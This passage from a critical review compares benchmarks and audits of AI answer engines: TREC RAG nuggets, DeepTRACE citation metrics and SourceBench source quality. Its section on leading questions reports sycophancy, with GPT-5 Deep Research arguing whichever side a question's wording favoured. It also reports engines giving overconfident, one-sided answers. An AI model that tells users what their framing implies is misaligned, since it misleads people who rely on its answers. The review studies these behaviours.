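The 2024 questions were 301 real Bing queries that called for long answers, such as "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". The organisers collected them shortly before the deadline, for much the same reason that the Stanford researchers took new questions from Reddit. For 2025 they wanted longer requests, which were hard to find, so they automatically turned clusters of related queries into 105 "narratives" of two or three sentences (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). The narratives are harder than single queries, but users did not write them. One is about the social effects of sport, from athletes'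 pay to the influence of equipment and training.

### Nuggets: what a good answer should contain

TREC grades content separately from citations, using a method from 2003. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe the current form. An assessor or a language model reads the relevant passages and lists "nuggets", short facts that belong in a good answer. Each nugget is either vital, meaning that a good answer must have it, or merely okay. The grader then marks whether an answer contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score gives no credit for partial matches:

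$$V_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\text{vital nuggets fully present}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

For the question about African rulers, four of the five automatic nuggets in a sample are vital. The grader found two of these four in a GPT-4o answer (that rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans, and that the trade depended on their involvement). It found the third only in part (that they exchanged slaves for firearms) and did not find the fourth (that they waged wars to capture more slaves). On this sample the answer scores 2/4, or 50%.

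An assessor took about two and a half hours per question to write the nuggets by hand, and about one hour to correct a model's draft. Pradeep and colleagues therefore tested whether a model could do all of this work. They compared rankings of systems using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.887 between fully automatic scores and scores from human-edited nuggets that people matched by hand, so the two methods put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order. It fell to 0.727, or about 86% of pairs, when the comparison was with nuggets that people wrote from scratch, though this covered only 20 questions. The average τ on single questions was lower still, between 0.36 and 0.54. The automatic method can therefore rank systems reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to which system answered a particular question better.

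### Support grades and who assigns them

Assessors compare a sentence with a cited passage and grade the support as full (1), partial (0.5) or none (0). Weighted precision divides the total score by the number of citations, and weighted recall divides it by the number of sentences. If an answer has three sentences, one with a fully supporting citation, one with a partially supporting citation and one with no citation, weighted precision is 1.5/2, or 75%, and weighted recall is 1.5/3, or 50%.

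To save money, TREC judges only the first citation of each sentence, so precision and recall are identical when every sentence has a citation. A sentence that draws on two passages gets at most half credit, even if the passages together fully support it. TREC's scores are therefore not comparable with those of ALCE or the Stanford audit, which both consider a sentence's citations together.

In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared grades from NIST's assessors and GPT-4o on nearly 11,000 sentences from 45 submissions. When the assessors graded without seeing GPT-4o's grades, the two agreed 56% of the time. Random grading with the same mix of grades would give about 34% agreement. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of cases, while the assessors found none in 35%. On another set of questions, where the assessors saw GPT-4o's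 grade first, agreement rose to 72%. This is weaker evidence that GPT-4o was right, because people tend to accept a suggestion they are shown. The assessors and GPT-4o agreed more closely on the ranking of systems than on individual grades, with τ above 0.79.

Thakur and colleagues then gave 537 of the disagreements to an independent judge. Where the assessors had worked from scratch, the judge agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the NIST assessor in 31%. The assessors sometimes missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, or wrongly marked a sentence as supported, apparently because they knew it was true. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, and once confused police with security specialists.

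The researchers conclude that a model can be a reliable alternative to human assessors. The evidence for this is a bit weaker than it sounds, because there was only one independent judge, and that judge was more lenient than both the model and the NIST assessors, rating half of the sample as fully supported. A different judge might have agreed with NIST more often. The choice of model is also somewhat arbitrary, since each TREC track picks its own LLM judge and, according to TREC, there is little evidence that these are the best available.

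### Well-supported answers that say little

In 2025, assessors graded 20 submissions for both nuggets and support. These six show how far the two can diverge:

| Submission | Passages | Vital nuggets covered (%) | Support, NIST assessors (%) | Support, GPT-OSS 120B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | Own search | 39 | 36 | 50 |
| IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 | Supplied | 29 | 48 | 60 |
| uema2lab_base | Own search | 27 | 7 | 12 |
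| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | Supplied | 19 | 79 | 87 |
| e5_monot5_searchR1 | Own search | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| no-llm-refined | Supplied | 6 | 84 | 95 |

The submission with the best citations, no-llm-refined, covered the fewest vital nuggets. Across all 20 submissions, however, the correlation between coverage and support is close to zero (about −0.1), so the results don't show a general trade-off. For example, e5_monot5_searchR1 did badly on both measures, and Kun-Third beat uema2lab_base on both. Support is therefore a poor guide to how complete an answer is, and an audit that measured only support would have ranked no-llm-refined first despite its low coverage.

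One team made both IDACCS submissions, using the same supplied passages and, judging by the names, the same model. The submissions' support scores still differ by 31 points, which retrieval can't explain. A University of Tokyo team apparently used GPT-4.1 to write the answers each time but varied the passages. Support was 54% with the supplied list and 48% and 42% with the team's own searches, while coverage of vital nuggets barely changed. Assessors graded support on only 17 narratives, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

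### Yes/no questions get the fewest citations

The Stanford audit did not establish whether some kinds of question get worse citations because the engine finds worse pages for them. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) removed retrieval by giving two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the documents that experts or earlier annotators had linked to each question. They asked the models for a citation and a verbatim quotation after every claim. Two of their three datasets, one biomedical and one covering 32 fields, contain yes/no questions and questions that call for a fact, a list or a summary.

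Yes/no questions had the lowest citation rates in both datasets, under every method of producing citations. The models tended to open with a bare yes or no and cite something only after a sentence or two. The right documents were already in the prompt, so at least part of the difference between question types arises when the model writes the answer. A model can copy a queen's name from a document, but it has to infer a "yes". This may explain why the Stanford study found the best citations for queries with short answers, even though yes/no answers are also short. It would be useful to test whether larger models do the same.

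Answers were also better when models omitted citations. On the biomedical yes/no questions, the models scored 81.8 in macro-F1, which averages performance on the yes and no cases, when the prompt only asked for citations, and 63.9 when the software enforced the required citation format. Yeginbergen and colleagues treat the higher score as a failure to cite rather than as good performance. That is fair in a test of citation, but a user who only wanted the right answer would have been better off without the enforced format.

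They also found that 81.8% of citations on the biomedical questions went to the first two of the five documents supplied. Unless those two held most of the evidence, the models were favouring the documents listed first.

### What a fixed collection gains and loses

The biggest advantage of a fixed document collection is that an experiment can change one part of the system and hold the rest constant. Gao and colleagues swapped retrievers, the Tokyo team swapped passages, and Yeginbergen and colleagues supplied the documents themselves. An outside auditor of ChatGPT search or Perplexity can do none of this. Anyone with the stored files can also run a new model on an old benchmark, whereas both the engines and the web change between audits of live engines.

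With a fixed document collection, much of what goes wrong in real products can't happen. A Wikipedia snapshot from 2018 contains no news, and if a system gives a newer, correct answer, the benchmark may mark it wrong. A benchmark that gives the model full passages will miss abstentions and errors like the PayPal answer in the first section, where the engine opened no pages.

Fixed collections change the unit of evidence too. TREC's assessors see a passage of roughly 500 to 1,000 characters, while someone who clicks a link in Copilot gets the whole page. The assessors can therefore mark a sentence as unsupported even though the next paragraph of the same page supports it. But a short passage is much easier to check, and a reader given the whole page might never find the relevant paragraph.

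Language models may also have trained on old test material. TREC's organisers used fresh queries in 2024 but accept that models have probably trained on the stored pages. Thakur and colleagues are not concerned about this when assessing support, because the grade depends only on whether the passage backs the sentence, wherever the sentence came from. Training on the stored pages matters more for faithfulness, since a model may write a sentence from memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree.

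A live audit is better evidence for choosing between products, even though it dates quickly, because none of these benchmarks tested an answer engine as users meet it. The fixed collection is more useful for finding out why systems do badly on list or yes/no questions. Auditors can make a live audit a little more repeatable by saving every answer and cited page on the day, so that others can at least grade the same evidence again.

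## Debate questions and expert questions: the DeepTRACE audit

The Stanford audit checked whether cited pages supported the sentences in answers to debate questions, but an answer can pass that check and still leave out every argument for the other side. Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Search Engines in an AI Era*, noticed this problem by watching people use answer engines. They later turned their observations into DeepTRACE, an automated audit that uses debate questions and expert questions.

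### What 21 users complained about

The researchers recruited people who had a PhD or were working on one, in fields such as medicine, meteorology and human-computer interaction. After a pilot with three people, 21 took part in 90-minute video sessions. Each person used Google's ordinary search and one answer engine (Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat) while saying aloud what they were thinking.

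In the first half, participants asked questions from their own field, so they could tell a good answer from one that only sounded good. One participant asked about a combination of three elements that no paper had yet covered, and the engine produced an answer anyway. In the second half, participants rated their agreement with contested statements from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public debates. The researchers then turned these statements into leading questions. Someone who agreed that zoos should exist might get "Why should zoos exist?", which assumes that view, or "Why should zoos not exist?", which assumes the opposite.

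From the transcripts, the researchers identified sixteen recurring failures. Nine of them later became DeepTRACE metrics:

| Failure | Participants who raised it | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Too little detail | 21 | None |
| Cited page doesn't support the statement | 21 | Citation accuracy |
| One-sided answers to opinionated questions | 19 | One-sided answer |
| Selective use of what a source contains | 19 | None |
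| Too few sources | 19 | None |
| Missing citations | 18 | Unsupported statements |
| No way to choose or filter sources | 17 | None |
| No clarifying questions or other human input | 17 | None |
| Overly confident language | 16 | Overconfident answer |
| Unclear why the engine chose its sources | 15 | Source necessity |
| Simplistic writing | 14 | Relevant statements |
| Extra work to verify answers | 14 | None |
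| Sources listed but not used | 13 | Uncited sources |
| Distrust of the sources | 12 (of 20) | Citation thoroughness |
| Several sources with the same content | 12 | Source necessity |
| Unfamiliar citation format | 12 | None |

The metrics do not fully capture some of the participants' complaints. Participants distrusted certain sources, such as a LinkedIn post cited on a scientific question, but citation thoroughness counts citations regardless of who wrote the page. They also complained about missing citations, but the corresponding metric counts statements that no listed source supports, so a sentence without a citation passes if any listed source backs it. No metric measures the lack of detail, which all 21 participants raised.

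Participants opened about one source per question on the answer engines and about four on Google. The engines listed only about four sources each time, so participants had less to open, and the difference is weaker evidence of blind trust than it seems.

Participants checked fewer citations when a question matched their view than when it opposed it. They hovered over an average of 1.08 citations and clicked on 0.48 for matching questions, compared with 2.95 and 1.72 for opposing ones. The participants were researchers and other highly educated people who knew they were being watched, so ordinary users probably check even less.

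### From an answer to two matrices

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 303 questions from those sessions for *DeepTRACE*. Of these, 168 are debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and 135 are expert questions, such as "What are the most relevant models used in computational hydrology?"

Browser scripts submit each question through each system's public website and save the answer, its citations and its list of sources. A language model (GPT-5 by default) then splits the answer into statements and marks each one as relevant or as filler, such as "That's a great question!" For debate questions, it also labels each statement as for, against or neutral towards the view the question assumes. Another tool downloads the text of every listed source. About 15% of the links fail, mostly because of paywalls and dead pages, and the researchers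 leave those sources out of any calculation that needs the text.

The next step is to fill in the citation matrix, which takes no judgement. The matrix has a row for each statement and a column for each source, and the cell *C<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if statement *i* cites source *j*, and 0 otherwise.

The support matrix has the same shape, but *S<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if source *j* supports statement *i*, whether or not the statement cites it. An LLM judge, which agreed only moderately with human annotators, decides this for every pair. The matrix shows whether the engine had a better page on its list and failed to use it. The Stanford annotators couldn't tell this because they read only the pages that a sentence cited.

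Venkit and colleagues illustrate the method with an answer that has seven statements and five sources. The table below uses their citations and totals, but some entries in the last column are illustrative.

| Statement | Sources it cites | Sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | None |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 (filler) | None | Not counted |

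Three of the statements support the view in the question, two oppose it and two are neutral. The judge gives the whole answer 4 out of 5 for how confident it sounds.

### The eight metrics

All eight metrics come from the two matrices and these labels. The researchers also set thresholds for "acceptable" and "problematic" scores and called anything in between "borderline".

| Metric | Definition | Example | Acceptable | Problematic |
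|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | The answer lacks statements for the view, statements against it, or both (debate questions only) | No | Under 20% of answers | 40% or more |
| Overconfident answer | The answer is one-sided and scores 5 out of 5 for confidence (debate questions only) | No | Under 20% of answers | 40% or more |
| Relevant statements | Relevant statements as a share of all statements | 6/7 | 90% or more | Under 70% |
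| Uncited sources | Listed sources that no statement cites, as a share of all listed sources | 0/5 | Under 5% | 10% or more |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports, as a share of relevant statements | 1/6 | Under 10% | 25% or more |
| Source necessity | The fewest sources that together support every supported statement, as a share of listed sources | 3/5 | 80% or more | Under 60% |
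| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement, as a share of all citations | 4/7 | 90% or more | Under 50% |
| Citation thoroughness | The same correct citations, as a share of all supporting pairs of statement and source | 4/10 | 50% or more | Under 20% |

The last two have the same numerator, the number of cells that are 1 in both matrices:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum C_{ij} S_{ij}}{\sum C_{ij}} \qquad \text{thoroughness} = \frac{\sum C_{ij} S_{ij}}{\sum S_{ij}}$$

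The example contains seven citations. Both citations for statement 3 are wrong, and so is statement 6's citation of source 4, so accuracy is 4/7. The answer cites four of the ten supporting pairs in the support matrix, so thoroughness is 4/10. Source necessity is 3/5 because three sources, either 1, 2 and 3 or 2, 3 and 4, are enough to support every statement that has any support.

Statement 6 shows how DeepTRACE's idea of support differs from the Stanford one. One of the listed pages supports the statement, so DeepTRACE doesn't count it as unsupported, but the page it cites does not. Citation recall, which considers only a statement's own citations, would be 4/6 here, while DeepTRACE's equivalent is 5/6.

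DeepTRACE is stricter in another respect, because it tests each source alone and doesn't combine two pages that each hold half of the evidence for a sentence. The judge can answer "full", "partial" or "none", but Venkit and colleagues don't explain whether a "partial" becomes a 0 or a 1 in the matrix. If it becomes a 0, DeepTRACE would count the first sentence of the earlier cycling answer as unsupported and both of its citations as wrong.

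Thoroughness is an odd thing to reward, because few readers would want every supporting page cited. If three pages support a sentence and the engine cites only the best one, it gets credit for one sentence-source pair out of three. The metric also conflicts with source necessity. If two pages both support every sentence, an engine that cites both throughout gets 100% for thoroughness but only 50% for necessity.

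### Results for search and research modes

Venkit and colleagues date their results to August 27, 2025, and count nine systems, but their tables list more because GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 search appear separately. The ICLR 2026 version, *DeepTRACE* by Venkit, Laban and colleagues, adds a second You.com research mode, ARI. All figures below are percentages except those in the first column.

| System | Statements per answer | One-sided | Over-confident | Relevant | Unsupported | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
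|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Search modes** | | | | | | | |
| You.com | 13.9 | 51.6 | 19.4 | 75.5 | 30.8 | 68.3 | 24.4 |
| Bing Chat | 10.5 | 48.7 | 29.5 | 79.3 | 23.1 | 65.8 | 20.5 |
| Perplexity | 18.8 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 | 31.6 | 49.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12.0 | 90.4 | 70.7 | 85.4 | 47.0 | 39.8 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 | 34.9 | 69.7 | 16.4 | 41.1 | 58.9 | 31.4 | 17.9 |
| **Research modes** | | | | | | | |
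| GPT-5 Deep Research | 141.6 | 54.7 | 15.2 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| You.com | 52.7 | 63.1 | 19.6 | 45.5 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.5 |
| You.com ARI | 39.1 | 0.0 | N/A | 37.2 | 62.9 | 39.3 | 96.8 |
| Perplexity | 30.1 | 63.1 | 5.6 | 22.5 | 97.5 | 58.0 | 9.1 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 94.8 | 0.0 | 13.2 | 90.2 | 62.1 | 13.2 |
| Gemini | 23.9 | 80.1 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 27.1 |

In the five research modes of the 2025 version, between 54.7% and 94.8% of answers to debate questions were one-sided. The text of the 2026 version still gives that range, although ARI, with almost 200 sources per answer, had no one-sided answers. With 168 questions, each percentage has a margin of error of several points, so the gap between GPT-5 Deep Research and You.com's main research mode could be due to chance, but Copilot's lead over both is too large for that.

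Longer answers were not reliably more balanced. This is surprising because an answer needs only one statement on each side to count as balanced, and a long report has many more chances to include both. Perplexity's search answers were longer than Bing's or You.com's but were one-sided much more often.

The share of unsupported statements ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5 Deep Research to 97.5% for Perplexity's research mode. Because GPT-5 Deep Research wrote about 142 statements per report, even this lowest share left roughly 15 relevant statements unsupported, compared with about two in a Bing Chat answer. Venkit and colleagues summarise citation accuracy as 40–80%, but GPT-5 search scored only 31.4%.

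DeepTRACE concludes that research modes improve balance and reduce overconfidence, but its table doesn't support the claim about balance. From search mode to research mode, one-sidedness fell for Perplexity, but it rose for You.com and almost doubled for Copilot. The share of unsupported statements more than doubled for all three, while citation accuracy changed by less than ten points.

These comparisons are also weak because the search results for You.com, Bing and Perplexity are probably a year older than the rest. Venkit and colleagues had already put the same 303 questions to these three engines in August 2024, for the user-study paper. The figures agree wherever both papers report them, including 18.8 statements per Perplexity answer and uncited shares of 36% for Bing and 8% for Perplexity. Two separate runs on live engines are unlikely to match so closely. The judge in 2024 was GPT-4o,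 so a stricter judge in the DeepTRACE audit could also explain some of the jump in unsupported statements.

The cleanest comparison is therefore between GPT-5 with and without Deep Research. Deep Research cut unsupported statements from 58.9% to 12.5% and raised citation accuracy from 31.4% to 79.1%. It barely changed overconfidence, which was 16.4% in search mode and 15.2% in research mode. The low overconfidence that Venkit and colleagues credit to research modes may come from newer models instead.

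Overconfidence also depends on one-sidedness, since only a one-sided answer can count as overconfident. The share of one-sided answers that sounded fully confident is more informative. It was almost all of them for Perplexity's search mode (81.6 of 83.4 points), 38% for You.com's search mode, and none for Copilot's research mode. The researchers call this calibration, but calibration means that a system sounds surer when it is more likely to be right, and DeepTRACE doesn't check whether answers are right.

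The DeepTRACE audit offers little comparison between debate and expert questions. It reports confidence separately for the two types. You.com and Bing Chat used less confident language on debate questions, whereas Perplexity used very confident language in over 90% of its answers to both types. The audit pools all 303 questions for its source and citation metrics, so the published tables don't show whether citations were worse on debate questions, as the Stanford audit would suggest.

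### Does a leading question deserve a two-sided answer?

The question "Why should we ban bottled water?" is worded as if we should. If an engine argues for a ban in reply, but against one when asked why we should not ban it, its answers follow the user's wording more than the evidence. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy.

Venkit and colleagues gave GPT-5 Deep Research both versions of the question, and each answer mostly supported the side the question favored. When asked why we should not ban bottled water, the model wrote that bottled water has the smallest environmental footprint of any packaged drink, that water systems serving about 21 million Americans violated health standards in 2015, and that a ban would cost jobs.

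This pair is good evidence that answers follow the question's framing, but the one-sidedness metric is weaker evidence because it scores each answer alone. An engine would also score as one-sided if it opposed a ban however the question was phrased, firmly contradicted the user, or made only neutral statements. To measure agreement with the user, researchers would need to ask both versions of every question and count how often the answer changes sides. A neutral version ("Should we ban bottled water?") would show how much of the one-sidedness comes from the wording.

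A one-sided answer to such a question is also not clearly a failure. Someone who asks for reasons to ban bottled water may be preparing one side of a debate, or may already know the opposing case. The question literally asks for reasons in favour, so an answer that gives them does what the user asked. A balanced essay might annoy that person as much as a one-sided answer annoyed the participants.

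In the user study, 19 of the 21 participants complained about one-sided answers. One pointed out that the cited sources had discussed both positives and negatives, and another objected that the engine would attribute opinions to her that she didn't hold. But the researchers had written the questions, so when participants asked for one side, it wasn't because they needed it.

The data on clicking are probably the best argument for balance. People who asked a question that matched their view opened a source less than half the time on average, so they were unlikely to see what the answer left out. A sentence or two on the main objection would barely inconvenience the debater and could help everyone else. One opposing statement is enough to satisfy the metric.

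The case is even stronger when the question assumes a fact. "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" presents a disputed prediction as settled, and an answer that only lists reasons implies that the prediction is correct. The engine should address the assumption. But where the evidence clearly favours one side, requiring a statement for the other would reward false balance, and DeepTRACE cannot identify such questions.

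The labels are also hard to apply in practice. GPT-5's defence of bottled water mentions that the rationale for a ban is to cut plastic waste, and then rebuts it. A judge could label the sentence that mentions it as neutral, as support for a ban or as part of the case against one. If an answer has few such sentences, how they are labelled determines whether it counts as one-sided.

### Numbers that don't fit together

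Several figures and formulas in the DeepTRACE papers contradict each other, though some of the errors are harmless. For example, the printed formula for uncited sources divides the number of *cited* sources by the number of listed ones, which would give 5/5 in the seven-statement example. The published value is 0/5, so the researchers evidently calculated it correctly but printed the wrong formula.

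The figures for Perplexity's research mode are harder to explain. Its answers averaged 30.1 statements, of which 22.5% were relevant, or about seven per answer. If 97.5% of those relevant statements had no support, only about one answer in six contained a supported one. Yet the same answers had about 0.2 citations per statement, or six per answer, and 58% of citations were correct. That makes three or four correct citations per answer, each of which requires a supported statement.

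Both figures can be right only if nearly all the correct citations belong to statements that the judge classified as filler. But the judge's instructions say that sentences with a citation are almost always relevant. Averaging answer by answer could distort the totals somewhat, but hardly this much. The figures for Copilot's research mode conflict in the same way, with 90.2% unsupported statements and 62.1% citation accuracy. Neither company's share of unsupported statements is safe to quote until someone recalculates these figures from the saved answers.

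Another pattern raises doubts about the relevance scores. For GPT-5 Deep Research, GPT-5 search and ARI, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%. Nothing in their definitions requires this, because the first is a share of all statements and the second is a share of relevant statements only. Perhaps the researchers calculated one number from the other here. It is also hard to believe that almost 88% of the sentences in Gemini's reports were filler.

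The stated number of checks doesn't match either. Venkit and colleagues mention 80,000 checks of whether a source supports a statement, the same figure as in the 2024 paper on three search engines. But GPT-5 Deep Research alone, with about 142 statements and 18 sources per answer, would need some 785,000 checks to fill its matrices. Venkit and colleagues may have carried over the old figure or checked only some of the pairs, which would make the scores for thoroughness and unsupported statements unreliable.

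Source necessity has a mathematical problem. The metric needs the smallest group of sources that includes at least one source for every supported statement, which is known as set cover. Venkit and colleagues instead describe finding a minimum vertex cover with the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm. If a line connects each statement to every source that supports it, a vertex cover is a selection of statements and sources that touches every line. Hopcroft–Karp finds a maximum matching, the largest possible set of lines that share no endpoints, and the size of that set equals the size of the smallest vertex cover.

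Suppose two pages each support the same two statements. One page is enough to cover both, so source necessity should be 1/2. But the largest matching pairs each page with a different statement, so the algorithm returns 2 and source necessity becomes 2/2.

Counting only the sources in the vertex cover doesn't fix this. In the seven-statement table above, the smallest vertex cover is statement 1 and sources 2, 3 and 5. That gives the right number of sources, but those three leave statement 1 without support. The published answer of 3/5, with sources 1, 2 and 3, is correct for set cover, so either the researchers worked out the example by hand or their code differs from their description. Set cover is hard in general, but standard optimisation software can usually solve it exactly for a few dozen sources.

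None of these problems affects the one-sidedness figures, which don't use the support matrix. The colour-coded score card needs more caution, because the researchers chose its thresholds themselves. In the 2024 paper they say they tried to balance practicality against high standards. In the 2026 version they link the thresholds to what users in their research would tolerate, but also call them "illustrative" and base their comparisons on the raw values.

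The DeepTRACE paper also applies its thresholds inconsistently. One-sidedness of 40% or more should count as problematic, but the score card marks You.com's 51.6% and Bing Chat's 48.7% as borderline. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the results table, which rates it borderline, but 40.3% in the text, which calls it problematic. The threshold between those ratings is 50%.

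## The quality of the pages cited: SourceBench and five kinds of query

Neither DeepTRACE nor the attribution test measures whether a cited page is reliable, so an answer that accurately repeats a propaganda site can score well on both.

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, asked four chat assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. Only about 2% of the rated sources that GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited had low credibility, but roughly one conversation in seven with either model included a disinformation site. On claims about the war in Ukraine, the four assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources, and about three quarters of these had ties to Russian propaganda outlets. (Some of these citations may be harmless, since an answer can link to a propaganda page in order to refute it.)

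A system can do well on support and badly on source quality, or the reverse. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 Stack Exchange questions to ten models and checked whether each citing sentence reflected the cited page and whether that type of page suited the subject. A personal blog might be suitable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. GPT-5 cited an unsuitable type of source in 8% of cases but misrepresented the page in 42%. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30% and 12%.

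Seo and colleagues call this a trade-off that no model avoids. But Claude Haiku's 30% is close to the average of 27%, so it is weak evidence that models that report their sources accurately choose worse ones. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) report that the quality of sources and the accuracy with which they are reported are largely independent in AI Overviews.

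### How SourceBench grades a page

*SourceBench*, which researchers at the University of California, San Diego released in February 2026, grades the cited pages rather than the answer. It takes 20 queries from each of five existing collections: shopping requests (such as one for a short trench coat under $50), questions that need several steps of reasoning, claims to fact-check, debate questions, and social questions from the forum Quora.

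The researchers ran the 100 queries through 12 systems and collected 3,996 sources. Eight of the systems are language models with web search. The other four are Google's ordinary search, represented by its top five results, and Exa, Tavily and Gensee, three AI search tools that developers connect to their own software.

A language model, Qwen-Plus, gives each page eight scores from 1 to 5. The last column below shows the scores the researchers gave one of their sample pages, the official documentation of the machine-learning library Apache Mahout.

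| Score | Weight | What earns a 5 | Mahout page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.5 | The page resolves the query, with no further searching needed | 5 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.5 | Claims cite primary sources, such as government or scientific pages | 5 |
| Objectivity | 1.5 | Neutral tone and several viewpoints | 3 |
| Freshness | 1 | Updated within about the last year | 5 |
| Author accountability | 1 | A named author with verifiable credentials | 4 |
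| Ownership | 1 | Contact details and leadership disclosed | 5 |
| Domain authority | 1 | Government or university site, major news outlet or established brand | 5 |
| Layout | 1 | No intrusive advertising | 5 |

The overall score is the weighted sum as a percentage of its maximum, 47.5:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{1.5\,(\text{relevance} + \text{accuracy} + \text{objectivity}) + \text{sum of the other five}}{47.5}$$

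The Mahout page gets 43.5 out of 47.5, or 92 out of 100. A page with a 1 for freshness and a 5 for everything else would also get 92. If the question is who runs PayPal, an outdated page can give the reader the wrong answer, although a judge that noticed this would presumably lower the accuracy score too.

The accuracy score partly measures how well a page documents its claims. The judge is given the text of the page but no outside evidence to compare it with, and under the rubric a plausible claim without references gets a 3 even if it is true.

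To test the judge model, two graduate students graded 45 pages by hand. The model's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.37 to 0.91 points, depending on the criterion, with the largest difference on freshness. *SourceBench* reports that every error is within 0.5 points, but its table lists three larger ones. The error in a page's average score was only 0.20, probably because errors on separate criteria partly cancel. The sample pages in the model's instructions also seem to come from the same 45, so agreement on new pages may be lower.

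### Results by kind of query

These are the overall scores, out of 100, for five of the systems and the average for all 12:

| System | Debate | Fact-checking | Shopping | Social | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 85.6 | 87.8 | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 90.4 | 86.0 | 84.5 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| Gensee | 85.4 | 85.9 | 79.4 | 77.9 | 76.7 |
| Google Search | 85.3 | 83.5 | 77.1 | 76.2 | 75.3 |
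| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 82.5 | 81.0 | 79.4 | 75.7 | 71.1 |
| Average of all 12 | 84.2 | 83.6 | 80.7 | 76.8 | 75.4 |

Debate questions got the best pages in SourceBench, but in the Stanford audit they were among the queries with the lowest citation recall. The two measures therefore seem to rank the kinds of question differently, though the comparison is loose because the engines and years also differ. The difference is plausible because reputable organisations have written plenty about most public controversies, but it is harder to write an answer in which those pages support every sentence.

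The pages cited for reasoning questions scored lowest, mainly because of low relevance. *SourceBench* treats this as a critical limitation of all the systems, but the rubric probably causes some of it. Only a page that resolves the whole query earns a 5 for relevance, and these questions are meant to require facts from more than one page. If a user asks whether the directors of two films came from the same country, a biography of one director is the right page to cite, but it would lose points because the reader still has to look up the other director.

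Pages for shopping queries were the freshest and the most cluttered, since shops and review sites update their specifications often and surround them with advertising. Pages for fact-checking queries were authoritative but older, and pages for social queries were fresh but less objective. The researchers describe these patterns in words and don't break the eight scores down by query type, so it is hard to tell how large the differences are. They also say that pages for both shopping and fact-checking queries had the highest factual accuracy.

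*SourceBench* states in its text that GPT-5 leads in all five categories, but its table shows Grok ahead by 0.16 points on debate, a difference too small to be meaningful with 20 queries. GPT-5's lead over the next-best system is large only on reasoning and social questions, at about nine points each. The lead comes more from authority, accuracy and objectivity than from relevance, where GPT-5 ranks sixth, just behind Google's ordinary search. Someone who wants the page most likely to contain the answer might reasonably prefer Grok or Gensee.

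Vykopal and colleagues got nearly the opposite ranking. In their test, 86% of Perplexity's rated sources were credible, the highest share of the four assistants, and GPT-5 had the lowest at 71%. The setting may be one reason, since GPT-5 reached 86% with its thinking mode on and 70% without it. The studies also differed in what they measured. Vykopal and colleagues rated whole websites, mostly using an existing database of media ratings, and tested claims that attract misinformation, while *SourceBench* graded individual pages cited for ordinary questions. I would not conclude from this evidence that either system cites better sources.

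### Do better pages make better answers?

*SourceBench* concludes that the quality of web sources strongly affects the quality of answers. It compares each system's source score with the share of its answers to 20 reasoning questions that exactly matched a reference answer. Across the nine systems that return text, the correlation is 0.77. But the source scores in its table are averaged over all 100 queries. With the source scores for the reasoning questions alone, the correlation drops to 0.66, and without GPT-5 it is 0.03.

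The answer scores are weak evidence as well. They range from 5% for GPT-4o to 18% for GPT-5. These scores are very low, perhaps because exact-match scoring gives no credit for a correct answer in a full sentence. Most of the percentages fit 20 questions asked three times each, which would mean that GPT-5 had 11 matches out of 60 and GPT-4o had 3.

On debate questions, *SourceBench* claims that source quality largely determines how well an answer covers different perspectives. Its table for these questions also repeats the source scores for all 100 queries. Coverage of perspectives has a correlation of 0.62 with those scores, but only 0.17 with the scores for debate questions. Grok cited the highest-scoring pages on debate questions, yet its answers ranked second to last for coverage. The three systems with the highest source scores, GPT-5, Grok and Gensee, were also the least likely to acknowledge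 that a question was disputed. Better pages may still help, but the results for these nine systems don't show that they do.

A better-controlled experiment gave two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, one with a reasoning mode and one without, the same two search tools. It measured the cited pages, not the answers. The researchers report that the simpler model with Gensee beat the reasoning model with Tavily, and infer that good search can replace advanced reasoning. Their overall scores don't follow from the eight page scores and the stated weights, however, and recalculating them reverses the top two:

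| DeepSeek version | Search tool | Published score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | Gensee | 76.0 | 85.4 |
| With reasoning | Tavily | 75.8 | 85.6 |
| With reasoning | Gensee | 74.1 | 83.4 |
| Without reasoning | Tavily | 70.1 | 79.0 |

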